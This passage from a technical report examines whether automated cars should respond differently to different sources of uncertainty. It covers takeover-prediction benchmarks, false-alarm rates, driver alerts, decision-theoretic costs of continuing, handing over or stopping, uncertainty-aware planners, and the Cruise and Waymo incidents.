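At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 m in the ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 normally allows before a stop. Suppose the temporary speed-limit sign is 75 cm wide and the camera has 2,000 pixels across a 60° view. The sign is then about four pixels wide at 361 m and about 13 at 108 m, which is three seconds away (author's arithmetic). Four pixels are too few to show whether the sign's design is new. A camera with a narrower view would give more detail, but no monitor, whichever kind of uncertainty it measures, can assess an object before the sensors resolve it.

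Other problems, such as nightfall, thickening fog and a film of dirt, may take minutes to become serious, and a map can show the end of a motorway several kilometres ahead. Liang limits adaptive time budgets to situations like these, which the system detects well in advance. When an obstacle suddenly enters the lane, too little time remains for a person to respond, so Liang leaves the response to automated fallback.

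In Grewal and colleagues' simulator tests, the best ensemble gave three seconds' warning of most failures, about a third of an 8.65-second time budget. Driving on a real road with a real driver would be a harder test.

### Predicting takeovers on real roads

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded people driving their own cars with driver assistance. A device on the windscreen filmed the road and the driver, and logged the car's speed, steering, pedals and radar. The dataset has grown from 129 hours at its first release in April to 204.9 hours from 173 drivers. The published results use a fixed 162.1-hour subset with 1,793 takeovers. In nearly all of these, openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, was steering while the car's own cruise control managed its speed.

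In the main takeover test, a model uses five seconds of data to predict whether the driver will take back control in the next three. In the detection version, the data include the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel. In the anticipation version, Wang and colleagues leave out those signals and end the data at least one second before the driver first acts.

The table gives the share of takeovers that the models caught when their thresholds allowed one false alarm an hour. For each version, it shows only the model that performed better at that threshold.

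| Version | Caught at all | At least 1 s ahead | At least 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection | 28% | 28% | 24% | 12% |
| Anticipation | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The detection model caught 28% of takeovers, and the median earliest warning for those was 3.0 seconds. This is the most the test allows, so some warnings might have come earlier with a longer horizon. About one in eight of all takeovers came with a full three seconds of warning.

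Allowing two false alarms an hour instead of one every two hours only raised the share of takeovers the same model caught from 27% to 30%. The model seems to get clear signals for some takeovers and almost no usable ones for the rest.

When the driver's own actions are hidden, the best model anticipates two of 92 takeovers. The 28% therefore comes mostly from detecting that the driver has already begun to brake or steer. That could help a car transfer control smoothly, but it is useless as a warning to the driver. Wang and colleagues also tried video models and up to a minute of earlier data, with little improvement. They conclude that the recordings lack the necessary information and suggest adding measurements of gaze or physiology.

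The openpilot software's own prediction of when it will disengage had an average precision of 0.293, compared with 0.771 for a simple model that uses statistics from the car's signals and 0.122 expected by chance. The logs for this comparison covered only five test drives with 30 takeovers. These drives were also unusually easy, judging by the simple model's score of just 0.479 on the full test set. The simple model also had the advantage of being trained on the benchmark's own definition of a takeover.

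These figures all measure how well a monitor predicts what the driver did, not whether the automated system will fail. Drivers take control for many reasons, such as turning off the road. In their separate collection, Wang and Zhou kept only 6,206 of the 16,446 takeovers for analysis after removing planned manoeuvres and unclear cases. Drivers can also miss the system's mistakes. If the system misread a sign and the driver did not notice, the benchmark would record no takeover and would count a monitor's correct warning as a false alarm.

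### One false alarm an hour

A commuter who uses automated driving for an hour a day, 230 days a year, would get 230 false alarms a year at a rate of one an hour. At the threshold Grewal and colleagues set for their ensembles, which gives one false alarm about every 17 minutes, the commuter would get more than 800.

One false alarm an hour looks tolerable in the BATON test because drivers took over more than 13 times an hour. In about 16 hours, with 217 takeovers, the model gave roughly 61 correct alarms and 16 false ones, so nearly four in five were correct. If a Level 3 car needed its driver once a month, a monitor with the same performance would give three or four correct alarms a year and 230 false ones, so only 1.4% would be correct. For half to be correct, it could raise no more than one false alarm in about 70 hours (author's arithmetic).

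Drivers may stop responding to handover requests if too many seem unnecessary. Liang and colleagues cite a warning from Huang and Pitts that drivers can mistake an early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they ignore it. The risk is greatest when the driver looks up and sees nothing wrong. A sign design that is new to the network may look ordinary to a person, so the driver may be unable to tell a correct request from a false one, and each such request gives the driver another reason to distrust the next.

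This argument is plausible, but a short experiment cannot show how a driver reacts to their two-hundredth false request. The harm each false request can do is clearer. If the driver ignores it, the car may stop on a motorway, and a driver who does respond has to take control in a hurry for no reason.

### Telling drivers that the car is unsure

A car could make false alarms less disruptive by first warning the driver that it may need help soon, then requesting a takeover only if the problem persists. If the warning proves unnecessary, the driver has only glanced at the road.

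Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, tested a preparatory alert of this kind. In an online simulation, 60 participants experienced takeover requests with and without the earlier alert, while traffic and their other activities varied. With the alert, they gave higher ratings for how much notice they had and how prepared they felt. They also understood the reason for the request better, and trust, fatigue and stress made less difference. Switching away from a very distracting task was only modestly easier with the alert and remained hard.

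These results are about how ready people felt, and an online study cannot establish how well they would control a moving car. The early alert also gave people both extra time and information about uncertainty, so a neutral chime at the same moment might have produced some of the benefit. Separating their effects would require a group that received an equally early signal with no mention of uncertainty.

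### When no alert comes

A preparatory alert depends on the car detecting its own problem. In a silent failure, such as when an ensemble confidently misreads a type of sign that was mislabelled in its training data, the car detects no problem and the driver receives no request to take over. Wang and Zhou found possible examples when they reviewed safety-critical takeovers on real roads. In 97 of 323 cases in which the car was closing fast on a vehicle ahead, that vehicle was missing from the logged signals, appeared late or did not match the video. The component responsible cannot be identified from the logs.

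Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied whether a display could help drivers catch such failures. In a simulator with a Level 2 system, 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 each met six hazards that the car failed to handle, without sounding a takeover request. Some hazards were in plain view, such as roadworks, and others were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle.

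The drivers were divided into four groups. One had no extra display, one saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, one saw the car's planned path, and one saw both. During a failure, the hazard had no box around it, or the planned path ran through the hazard. Drivers with a display could therefore compare it with the road, without relying on the car to detect its own mistake.

Drivers did not take over in about 15% of the events. The average lead time was 1.1 seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers 15 m in that time and needs 12 m to stop under hard braking of 8 m/s², which leaves almost no margin (author's arithmetic). A takeover counted as successful once the driver had turned the wheel or pressed the brake far enough. The experiment then skipped the rest of the event, so some successful takeovers might have ended in a crash.

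The type of display had no significant overall effect on whether drivers took over. Lighting and visibility mattered far more, with drivers acting about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view and about 0.6 seconds later at night. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect of the displays, since it had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

The boxes did raise drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the displays help by making drivers more aware. However, drivers filled in the questionnaire after each event, and someone who has just avoided a hazard may well remember being more aware of it than they were.

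Showing the planned path raised trust by 15.5 points compared with no display, and showing both the path and the boxes raised it by 20.8, against an average score of 46. But the system was failing in every one of these events, so the added trust could lead people to check a failing car less often.

These drivers were also well placed to notice a failure, because they had practised with one beforehand and their job was to supervise the car. A Level 3 driver who is reading would not notice a missing box on the windscreen.

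Neither experiment tested whether drivers benefit from knowing the source of the uncertainty as well as its amount. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze compared a preparatory alert with none. The silent-failure displays showed what the car had detected and its planned path, but the designers left out confidence scores to avoid overloading the driver. A direct test would give every driver an alert at the same moment. Some would hear only that uncertainty was high, and others would also hear the reason, such as an unfamiliar road layout or a blocked left camera. Researchers could compare how soon each group looked at the right part of the road and how well they drove in the seconds that followed.

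## Does knowing the source change the best response?

Even a perfect, timely label for the source of uncertainty is useful only if it changes what the car should do. We can check this with decision theory by calculating each option's expected loss with and without the label and seeing whether the option with the lowest loss changes.

### Costing the three options

A Level 3 car that may be about to fail can continue, ask the driver to take over, or stop. The possible harms include crashes, delay, annoyance and, if the car stops, being hit by another vehicle. The values assigned to these harms below are invented and in arbitrary units, and all calculations from them are this report's own.

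| Situation | Continue | Request the driver | Stop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfamiliar fog, well ahead | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Model in doubt about an object three seconds away | 50 | 53 | 20 |
| Average, if both are equally likely | 75 | 29 | 20 |

With the fog still well ahead, the driver has time to get ready, so a handover request has little downside. When the car is three seconds from the object, most drivers who have been reading don't have time to take over. A request would then change little about how the car reaches the object, and the alarm would add a small risk that a startled driver swerves.

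A car that cannot tell the situations apart should always stop, for a loss of 20. With a perfect label, it would ask the driver to take over in the fog and stop for the object, which would reduce the average loss by 7.5, to 12.5.

Real labels are sometimes wrong. If the car mistakes the fog for the object, it stops unnecessarily and pays 15 more than it needed to. If it mistakes the object for the fog, it hands over too late and pays 33 more. When both mistakes have the same probability, e, the average cost is:

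12.5 + ½(15e + 33e) = 12.5 + 24e

This is below 20 only if e is less than about 31%.

That tolerance depends on the two situations being equally common. If only one in twenty is fog, even a perfect label saves 0.75, and a label helps only if it is wrong less than 2.3% of the time. Above that rate, too many of the "fog" labels would be applied to objects three seconds away.

The loss from stopping matters as much as the label's accuracy. On a quiet road with a clear shoulder, that loss might be 4. The car should then stop in both situations, so the label has no value. In a live lane of a busy motorway, the loss might be 60. Continuing is then the response to the object with the lowest loss, and even a perfect label would reduce the loss by only 1.5.

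### Source or time?

The fog and the object in the example differ both in the type of uncertainty they produce (distributional for the fog, model for the object) and in how much time is left. Either difference could explain why they seem to call for different responses. Swapping the timings shows which one matters.

Suppose the unfamiliar fog is now three seconds away, behind the crest of a hill, and the object with high model uncertainty is well ahead. If the losses depend on the time left, the car should stop for the fog and ask the driver to take over for the object. A car that still chose its response by the uncertainty label would ask the driver to take over for the fog, with a loss of 53, and stop for the object, with a loss of 20. Its average loss would be 36.5, far worse than if it stopped every time.

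In this example, once the available time is known, the source of the uncertainty doesn't change the best response. The car should ask the driver to take over if there is plenty of time and stop if there are only three seconds.

A supporter of source-based responses could answer that time to failure is hard to estimate and that the source of the uncertainty might serve as a substitute. Fog, snow and foreign road signs are often predictable well in advance, while uncertainty about a single object usually begins only when the sensors can make out the object.

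But exceptions are common. An unfamiliar load can fall off a lorry just ahead, and a map can mark a junction where the model has often made mistakes. Suppose 70% of unfamiliar situations leave plenty of time and 70% of cases of model uncertainty leave three seconds. Even always identifying the source correctly would reduce the average cost only from 20 to 19.7. It is probably more useful for timing to know whether the problem is a road condition or a single object, and a car can often establish that without estimating its uncertainty.

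The penalty for a handover request can also differ between two situations with the same source of uncertainty. An unfamiliar road sign may be clear to the driver, while unfamiliar fog blocks the driver's view too. If fog raised the penalty from 5 to 25, stopping early would be better than a request, even with plenty of warning. To choose between them, the car would need information about what the driver can see.

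### A published rule for takeover requests

*Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) presents a full decision model for takeover requests. The car can be in autonomous, manual or emergency mode. In emergency mode, it heads for a safe spot and stops as fast as it can. The car repeatedly forecasts the road, the driver's state and its own operating conditions, for example over ten half-second steps.

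When the probability of leaving the operational design domain (ODD) exceeds a threshold, the car compares the expected utility of driving itself with that of manual driving. Utility can cover safety, comfort and travel time, and higher is better. If manual driving scores higher, the car asks the driver to take over. Otherwise it enters emergency mode, because it is about to exceed its limits and the driver is expected to do even worse.

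With the invented costs, this rule gives the right answer both times. In the fog, asking the driver to take over has a lower cost than continuing (5 against 100), so the car asks. For the object, asking has a slightly higher cost than continuing (53 against 50), so the car stops instead.

The second answer depends on a narrow margin because the rule never compares stopping with the other two options. If the expected loss from continuing towards the object were 60 instead of 50, the car would ask the driver to take over, with an expected loss of 53, even though the expected loss from stopping would still be 20. A car should calculate the expected loss for all three options.

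Ríos Insua and colleagues tested a simplified version on a simulated single-lane road with rocks and puddles. The driver was either aware or distracted, and the car estimated the driver's state from how often they blinked. An aware driver took one time step to respond to a request, and a distracted driver took three. Hitting a rock carried a penalty of 100 units, and skidding carried a penalty of 10.

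In 1,000 simulated journeys, every crash happened while a distracted driver was in control. When Ríos Insua and colleagues made the car slower to hand over and quicker to take control back, crashes and skids fell substantially. Adding puddles at first made journeys worse, because the car made more requests. With still more puddles, journeys improved again, because the car detected poor driving more often and refused to hand over.

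These results support a rule that takes the driver's state into account. They don't show that automated driving is safer, because the simulated car detected every rock three cells ahead and never misidentified one. There was therefore no model flaw or unfamiliar object to diagnose. The model has no label for the source of uncertainty and bases its decisions on the road forecast, the chance of leaving the ODD and the driver's state.

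### Planners that act on uncertainty

The simplest way to use uncertainty is to compare it with a single threshold. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025) combines two measures of how much a planner's candidate paths vary into one score, and requests human intervention at the first frame in which the score exceeds a threshold. If both situations in the example crossed the threshold, a car using this method would ask the driver to take over each time. Its average loss would be 29, which is worse than that of a car that always stopped.

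A single uncertainty score is more useful if engineers can convert it into a probability of failure. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated drives into ten groups by their uncertainty, measured with Monte Carlo dropout. The share of drives that ended in a collision, left the road or did not finish rose from 1.01% in the lowest group to 14.96% in the highest. A car could use such probabilities to apply the threshold described earlier for rejecting an output, without knowing the source of the uncertainty. However, these probabilities describe whole drives, so they do not show how soon a failure will come.

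Other planners respond to uncertainty by changing how they drive. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) describes a planner that shifts from its learned driving policy towards a rule-based one when its best candidate paths are widely spread. The paper calls this spread epistemic uncertainty but says it typically comes from unpredictable traffic, which many researchers would class as data uncertainty. A car that chose its response based on that label could choose wrongly, even if it measured the uncertainty accurately.

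In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) used an ensemble of networks to choose a path in unfamiliar places. Each network scores a path by how likely an expert driver would be to take it. The cautious version of the planner takes the lowest score each path received from any network, then picks the path whose lowest score is highest. If two networks rate a swerve at 0.9 and a third rates it at 0.1, while all three rate slowing down at 0.6, the car slows down. Another version averages the networks' log scores.

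The networks were trained in one simulated town and then tested on sharp turns, hills and roundabouts that the town did not have. The table gives the percentage of drives completed without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One network, disagreement ignored | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

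Accounting for disagreement helped in all three settings, although the cautious planner still failed on more than half of the roundabout drives. Filos and colleagues also recorded the disagreement four seconds before crashes and found it a useful warning signal.

When the networks disagree too much, another version of the planner asks an expert what to do and learns from the answer. In the experiments the expert was the simulator's autopilot, which, unlike a distracted driver, can respond immediately. Filos and colleagues mention that a real car could ask the driver to take control or fall back on a safe policy, but they give no rule for choosing between the two. Their single measure of disagreement would not distinguish an unfamiliar roundabout from a familiar kind of junction that the networks had learned badly.

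Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) measured two kinds of uncertainty separately in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*. They trained a simulated truck to cross a junction where obstacles hid some of the traffic. For each action, every network in an ensemble estimated a range of possible outcomes. They used the spread of those outcomes to measure data uncertainty, such as whether a hidden car would appear, and disagreement between the networks to measure epistemic uncertainty.

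The truck responded the same way whichever uncertainty exceeded its threshold. It stopped before the junction if it still could, and otherwise followed the networks' recommendation. The table shows the results in dense traffic like that in training.

| Limit on data uncertainty | Limit on epistemic uncertainty | Collisions | Average time to cross |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
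| 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

This is the best evidence here that separate measurements can help. Starting from the second row, tightening the limit on data uncertainty removed the remaining collisions but added 23.9 seconds, while adding a limit on epistemic uncertainty removed them and added only 1.7 seconds. The response never changed, so the benefit came from deciding more precisely when to stop. Hoel and colleagues did not compare this with a limit on a single well-calibrated probability of collision, which might have worked just as well.

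In a further test, the crossing cars drove faster than any in training. A strict limit on epistemic uncertainty prevented collisions from increasing, but the truck more often waited until the test ran out of time. Waiting indefinitely at a junction is also a hazard in traffic.

Another of their experiments came closer to matching a response to a source of uncertainty. In light traffic, they trained the truck to give more weight to the worst outcomes, and it learned to slow down as it passed the obstacles that hid the crossing road. Collisions fell from 10.8% to 0.1%, while the average crossing time rose from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds. Slowing down is a good response to a hidden road because the view improves as the truck moves forward. The truck learned this behaviour from the penalties used in training, without needing a label for the source of uncertainty.

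*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also estimates data and epistemic uncertainty separately. Like Hoel and colleagues' method, it treats disagreement within an ensemble as a single measure of epistemic uncertainty, without separating out distributional uncertainty.

### Giving the planner perfect information

An uncertainty-aware planner could perform poorly because of bad uncertainty estimates or because of the planner itself. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, ruled out the first cause by supplying perfect information about the uncertainty. They trained simulated cars to drive 150 m along a straight road behind slow traffic, and erased some of the nearby vehicles from the cars' view. One car received a code showing exactly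 which vehicles were missing, while another received the same incomplete view without the code.

The uninformed car drove defensively, braking often and leaving long gaps even when its view was correct. The informed car braked less in every test and tended to follow more closely. It increased its distance when the code showed that a vehicle ahead was missing from its view. A third car, trained only with a correct view, always hit the vehicle in front when that vehicle was invisible.

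The information therefore changed the car's behaviour in a sensible way, but it did not make the car reliable. The informed car completed only a third of the drives in which the faults kept changing, even though it had trained for those conditions. The code also gave much more useful information than a source label such as "distributional uncertainty", because "the vehicle directly ahead is missing" identifies both the error and its location. Grabowsky and colleagues did not test whether also knowing why the vehicle was missing would have helped.

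### Asking only when the answer would change the plan

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected reduction in loss from learning something before acting. In the fog example, it is 7.5. A car can calculate it for any question, including whether an object is solid or what another driver intends.

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built on this idea. The car drives with fast onboard software and can consult a slower, more capable AI model in the cloud. Before relying on the cloud model, the system generates several plausible versions of the scene, varying what each uncertain object is and where it is. It plans a path through each version and estimates how much knowing the true version would reduce the planning cost.

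If the onboard model cannot tell whether an object on the verge is a bin or a post, the best path is the same either way, so identifying the object has no value. If the object is in the lane and could be an empty carton or a block of concrete, whether the car should brake may depend on which it is. The source and amount of uncertainty could be the same in both cases.

In simulated tests, the system made 50% fewer unnecessary cloud requests than one that asked at fixed intervals. It also completed over 6% more journeys and cut the time taken by up to 26.2% when obstacles were moving. Chen and colleagues separate uncertainty about what an object is from uncertainty about where it is, because the planner uses them differently. Neither corresponds to model or distributional uncertainty. The method can fail if none of the generated scenes resembles the real one, so the system may never query the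 cloud about an obstacle it has missed altogether.

Sometimes the car can find the answer by moving. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, studied merging and junctions without traffic lights, where the car does not know how another driver will respond. Their planner can choose movements that reveal more about that driver. It converts the variance of its estimate of the driver's character into a score called clarity:

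clarity = 1 / (1 + variance)

A variance of 4 gives a clarity of 0.2, and a variance of 0.25 gives 0.8. When clarity is low, the planner requires a larger safety margin and gives more weight to learning about the driver. As clarity rises, it shifts that weight to completing the manoeuvre. Across 5,000 simulations, Wang and colleagues report success rates of 94.6% for merging and 93.2% at junctions, with collision rates of 1.2% and 1.4%. The planner tracks only one uncertain quantity, but it can drive in a way that will soon resolve the uncertainty, an option missing from the choice between continuing, requesting a handover and stopping.

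The table compares the main designs.

| Work | Uncertainty used | Response | Model separated from distributional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ríos Insua and colleagues | Future road and driver state | Continue, request the driver or stop | No |
| Filos and colleagues | Disagreement in an ensemble | Choose a cautious path or ask an expert | No |
| Hoel and colleagues | Data and epistemic, separately | Same stop for both | No |
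| Grabowsky and colleagues | Exact list of missing vehicles | Learned speed and distance | No |
| Chen and colleagues | What an object is and where it is | Ask a cloud model if the plan could improve | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Another driver's character | Probe, then complete the manoeuvre | No |

None of these designs tests whether a car should respond differently to model and distributional uncertainty. Several show that accounting for uncertainty can improve a plan without distinguishing between the two.

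### Three incidents on public roads

In simulations, researchers choose the penalties for bad outcomes. Real incidents show which outcomes a designer might overlook, but the public record rarely includes a system's internal uncertainty.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. Cruise told the US regulator NHTSA in its recall report that the car had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so it moved out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view, but the system did not classify or track them.

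A person trapped under a car is surely rare in training data, so the scene may well have been unfamiliar to some part of the system. But a rule that triggered a minimal-risk manoeuvre in unfamiliar scenes could have produced the same movement, because pulling over is one such manoeuvre. The useful distinction was between staying still and moving to the roadside. If the harm of blocking the lane is scored at 20 and the harm of moving with a person underneath at 1,000, the car should stay still whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds 2%, whatever the source of the uncertainty.

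The system's classification of the impact was clearly wrong. The error might have been a model flaw if the training data covered that kind of collision, or a failure on an unfamiliar input if it did not. An outsider cannot tell which without access to the training data, or know whether any uncertainty score was high before the car moved off.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because of an error in a far more ordinary situation. The driverless cars could pass a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 violations that school year and told Waymo that some of them happened after a software update meant to fix the problem.

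School buses are a normal part of American traffic and the violations were repeated, which suggests a systematic error more than a response to unfamiliar input. The fault may still not have been in a learned model. The car might have missed the stop arm, or detected it and applied the traffic rule wrongly. Outsiders cannot tell which from the car's movements, or whether the system was uncertain. If it was confident, neither a source label nor an error score from the same model would have triggered a better response.

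Stopping was the right choice there, since the law required it and other drivers should have expected it. On 20 December 2025, however, a power cut disabled traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars added to the disruption by standing still at junctions and in traffic.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a confirmation request before they cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

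Waymo had designed a response to dark traffic lights, so they were not wholly unforeseen, but it was unusual for so many cars to meet one at the same time. Waymo's account does not establish why each car stalled or how uncertain it was. It does show that the downside of asking for help depends on how many other cars are asking, which no car can determine from its own camera images. Waymo planned, among other changes, to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with less hesitation.

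### When help is somewhere else

A driverless car has no driver to take over, so its main alternative to continuing or stopping is remote assistance. A person elsewhere looks at the car's data and answers a question or suggests a route, while the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. As with a takeover request, this is useful only if the response comes in time. If an object is three seconds away, there is no time for a reply, so the car has to slow down or stop before asking.

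With more time, the choice depends on how likely the car is to get a prompt answer if it asks for help. Suppose the unfamiliar fog is well ahead, and stopping now, in a good place, has a loss of 20. Asking for help instead has a loss of 5 if the answer comes in time and 40 if it comes too late, because the car then has to stop in a worse place at the edge of the fog. Asking has the lower expected loss only if the chance of an answer in time is above 57% (author's arithmetic).

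That chance can fall quickly. Five operators who need 30 seconds per request can answer ten requests a minute. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes 200 cars are waiting, and the next car that asks for help because it is in doubt will be stopped in the road for 20 minutes before it gets an answer (author's arithmetic).

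The source of uncertainty can affect how useful a remote operator is. A person can often identify an object that the car's model does not recognise. If mud on the camera hides the object, the operator sees the same obscured image and may not be able to identify it either, unless another camera has a clear view. This is a reason to separate data uncertainty from the other kinds, although a check for a blocked camera could serve the same purpose.

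When an operator can help, it matters much less whether the car can tell model uncertainty from distributional uncertainty. An operator can recognise a temporary road sign equally well whether the car's training data contained ten examples of it or none.

Unfamiliar events may still deserve separate treatment across a fleet. A power cut or a new type of road sign can affect hundreds of cars, whereas a muddy lens affects only one. One operator's answer could then serve every car in the area and shorten the queue of requests. The operator's software could find such problems by grouping requests by place, time and image, without each car having to identify the source of its uncertainty.
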